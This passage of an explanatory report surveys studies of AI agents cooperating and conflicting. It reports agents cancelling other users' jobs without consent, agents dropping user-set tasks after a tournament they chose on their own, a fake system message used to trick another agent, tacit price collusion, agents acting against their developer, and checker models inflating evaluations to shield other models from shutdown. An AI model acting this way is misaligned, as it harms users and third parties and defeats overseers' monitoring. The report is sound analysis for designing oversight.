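Some agents did come into conflict. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually had better group scores than other runs of the same scenario. But a better group score doesn't help the researcher whose job another agent cancelled, which is a reason to be careful about using group scores to measure cooperation between principals.

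Competing firms would be harder to bring together than these users. They may not accept a common lead, and each has a reason to exaggerate the value of its own jobs. Contracts that align their payoffs can give them more interests in common.

### Agents that think they are alike

Two agents that run on the same model might have something in common even if their principals do not. An agent that expects a copy of itself to make the same choice has a selfish reason to cooperate, because it can then expect the copy to cooperate too. It might also favour agents that run on the same model.

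Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, looked for such effects in a public goods game of 20 rounds. In each round, two players received 10 points and decided how many to put into a pot, which grew by 60% before they split it equally. For each point a player contributed, it lost 0.2 points and the other player gained 0.8. A selfish player would therefore keep everything, unless it expected the other player to be a copy that would match its choice. In that case, it would expect 16 points from contributing everything and 10 from contributing nothing.

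Long and Teplica told the models either that they were facing "another AI agent" or that they were facing themselves. The second statement was false in the two-player games, which paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3. As the argument about copies predicts, models instructed to put their own payoff first gave more when told they were facing themselves, except for Llama. The argument does not explain why models instructed to put collective welfare first generally gave less.

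A firm could not rely on this effect, because its size and even its direction changed with the details of the experiment. In the first set of games, selfish Sonnet 4 players gave 3.0 to 3.9 points more per round to a supposed copy. Long and Teplica then reworded the instructions, stopped reminding the models whom they were facing, and no longer asked for their reasoning. With those changes, these players gave between 0.3 points less and 0.5 points more. In games among four real copies of Sonnet 4, players told to serve the group gave up to 2.5 points more when they knew about the copies, whereas in the first set of games they had mostly given less.

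More recent models do show some favouritism. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested whether five models would act for another agent's benefit in seven settings, for example by giving up computing time or comforting an agent that was struggling. Claude Opus 4.8 did so 38% of the time on average, and the others 27 to 32%. Claude and Gemini 3.1 Pro did more for agents of their own family, while Grok 4.3 did less for other Groks. On average, a model helped its own family up to 13 percentage points more or less often than it helped the rest.

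In a test about sharing resources, Claude's behaviour changed reliably with the other agent's label but not with its underlying model. Claude gave resources to GPT-5.5 51% of the time when the researchers labelled it as Claude Opus 4.8, but gave them to a real Opus 4.8 labelled as GPT-5.5 only 15% of the time.

This makes family favouritism a poor basis for cooperation between firms. Buying the same model does not give two firms a common interest, and a cheat can copy a label as easily as it can take a new name. Cassel and colleagues give the example of a lender whose agent offers less credit to customers represented by GPT agents than to those represented by Claude agents. The lender may not notice, because Claude seldom mentioned the label in its explanations. When it shared with an agent labelled Claude, it usually called this efficient, and when it refused another agent, it usually said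 it was staying focused on its own task.

Kindness towards other agents has a similar weakness. In one test, Claude nearly always kept to its own task when another agent seemed calm or moderately troubled, but was extremely likely to abandon it when the other agent expressed strong distress. A dishonest agent could exploit this just by faking strong distress. Some agents already try cruder tricks. When a Kimi agent would not give up its place in a queue for computing time, a Gemini agent sent it a fake system message telling it that the simulation was over and that it should cancel its jobs. Agents generally recognised where such messages came from.

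### Training on a shared reward

A developer can try to train a common interest into a model by rewarding every agent in a group for the group's total result. In the game that Yadav and colleagues designed, sending useful information would then raise the sender's own reward, so training would favour agents that share it.

Shared rewards make it harder for an agent to learn which of its actions helped, because the total reward also varies with what the other agents do. If the others' results vary independently and by similar amounts, the number of trials needed to detect a benefit of a given size from one agent's help grows in proportion to the number of other agents, so it takes nine times as many trials with nine others as with one. An idle agent also receives the full reward whenever the rest do well, so training only weakly discourages idleness.

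Agents may also learn to cooperate too widely. If every agent that a model meets in training shares its reward, helping any agent is rewarded as much as helping only those that serve the same principal, so the model isn't trained to distinguish between them. The difference matters when the model meets another firm's agent, or a fellow agent that is doing something their developer has forbidden. *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (Patel, 2026) recounts how OpenAI agents cooperated against the company's intentions in the summer of 2026, after it had trained a model to collaborate with other agents. Cassel and colleagues note that commentators dispute whether such training was the cause.

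### Interests that leave out the principal

Shared interest is a sound basis for cooperation among agents of one firm if the firm gives them clear procedures and makes someone responsible for priorities. Between firms, it supports only favours that benefit the helping agent's own principal. In both cases, the interests that matter are those of the principals, but agents can share interests that serve someone else or nobody.

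In the test where three agents each had to rewrite the same software in a different language, some groups running Mythos 5 held a tournament to see which language performed best. The losers then gave up the tasks their users had set. This was much better than sabotage, but the users had not agreed to let a tournament decide. The agents could have asked a person to step in, as agents did in many runs that ended in a truce.

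Cooperation among agents sometimes benefits their principals and harms outsiders. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell goods that cost them all the same amount. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no way to talk, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. The pricing programs in Calvano and colleagues' study had to learn to retaliate before they could keep prices high, but copies of one model may converge on a high price partly because they reason alike, without sending any messages that a regulator could find.

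Common interest among agents is most dangerous to a principal that uses one agent to check another, because the checker may side with the agent it is supposed to watch, and the check would then fail. Cassel and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Potter and colleagues in which all eight models tested took steps to protect another model from being shut down, such as inflating its evaluation. Using a checker from a different model family would avoid favouritism towards its own family, but not a general willingness to protect other agents. A firm therefore needs to test whether its checker reports the agents it works alongside, including when they ask it not to.
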